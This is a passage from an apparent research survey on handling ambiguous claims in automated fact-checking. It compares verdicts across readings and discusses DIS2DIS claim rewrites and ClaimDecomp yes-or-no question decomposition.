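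### Giving each reading its own verdict

A more direct solution is to write out each reading of a claim and check it. Liu and colleagues suggest that fact-checking may need to change because a claim can have both true and false interpretations, but their classifier flags claims without checking them.

Metropolitansky and Larson's test for missing context could help decide which ambiguities need this treatment. In their example, a program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and call the claim false, although the original sentence was true. They therefore compare the verdict on the short claim with the verdict on a version that includes all the relevant context, and treat missing context as a problem only if the two verdicts differ.

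A system could apply the same idea to readings by writing an unambiguous version of the claim for each one, looking for evidence on each version separately, and comparing the verdicts. The ambiguity matters to the fact-check only if the verdicts differ, which means the claim is true on one reading and false on another. The paraphrase method can't find such claims. AmbiEnt defines ambiguity in a similar way, but uses a change of NLI label instead of a change of verdict.

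DIS2DIS takes a step in this direction by having models rewrite a claim so that the given evidence clearly supports it. One claim is that the king of Cambodia has power. According to the evidence, he has no political power under the constitution, but a former king's word carried a lot of influence. The rewritten claim is that the king "has no political power, but has had influence".

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos collected the dataset's 1,501 rewrites by passing each rewritten claim to another annotator until one judged that the evidence supported it, with a limit of three rewrites. One rewrite was often not enough. In a test question, the claim was that gold is the highest award an album can get. The evidence listed platinum, multi-platinum and, highest of all, diamond, but 15% of annotators wrote that platinum was the highest and another 6% chose multi-platinum. Apparently these annotators stopped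 reading once they found a reason to reject the original claim.

In a human evaluation, the best model disambiguated claims 72% of the time. This isn't comparable with GPT-4's 32% on AmbiEnt, because a DIS2DIS model receives evidence that points to the supported reading and has to produce only one rewrite.

Some of the rewrites also add facts instead of choosing between meanings. One turns the claim that you can get held back in 7th grade into a claim that this happens "in certain countries". In the part of the dataset that focuses on ambiguous claims, the rewrites are on average nearly 50% longer than the originals. Adding facts is less of a problem here than in AmbiEnt, since the aim is to give readers an accurate statement. But a system that always looks for a supported version could obscure how misleading the original claim was. It might rewrite the Obama claim as "The market crashed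 around the time Obama was elected" without mentioning that the causal reading is false. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos say a rewrite isn't meant to represent what the speaker intended.

Asking questions about a claim avoids this bias. ClaimDecomp breaks more than 1,000 political claims into yes-or-no questions whose answers affect the verdict, including some about what a claim only implies. Its annotators wrote the questions after reading a paragraph by professional fact-checkers. For the Obama claim, suitable questions would be "Did the market crash around the time of the election?" and "Did the election cause the crash?" Answering both would be more informative than a verdict of "barely true" because readers could see which part of the claim is wrong.

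These questions could also provide a better test for an ambiguity detector. Researchers could check whether the paraphrase that triggered a flag states an implication the annotators had identified. In the Obama example, a paraphrase about the market reacting to the election would pass, while one that only added "in 2008" would not.
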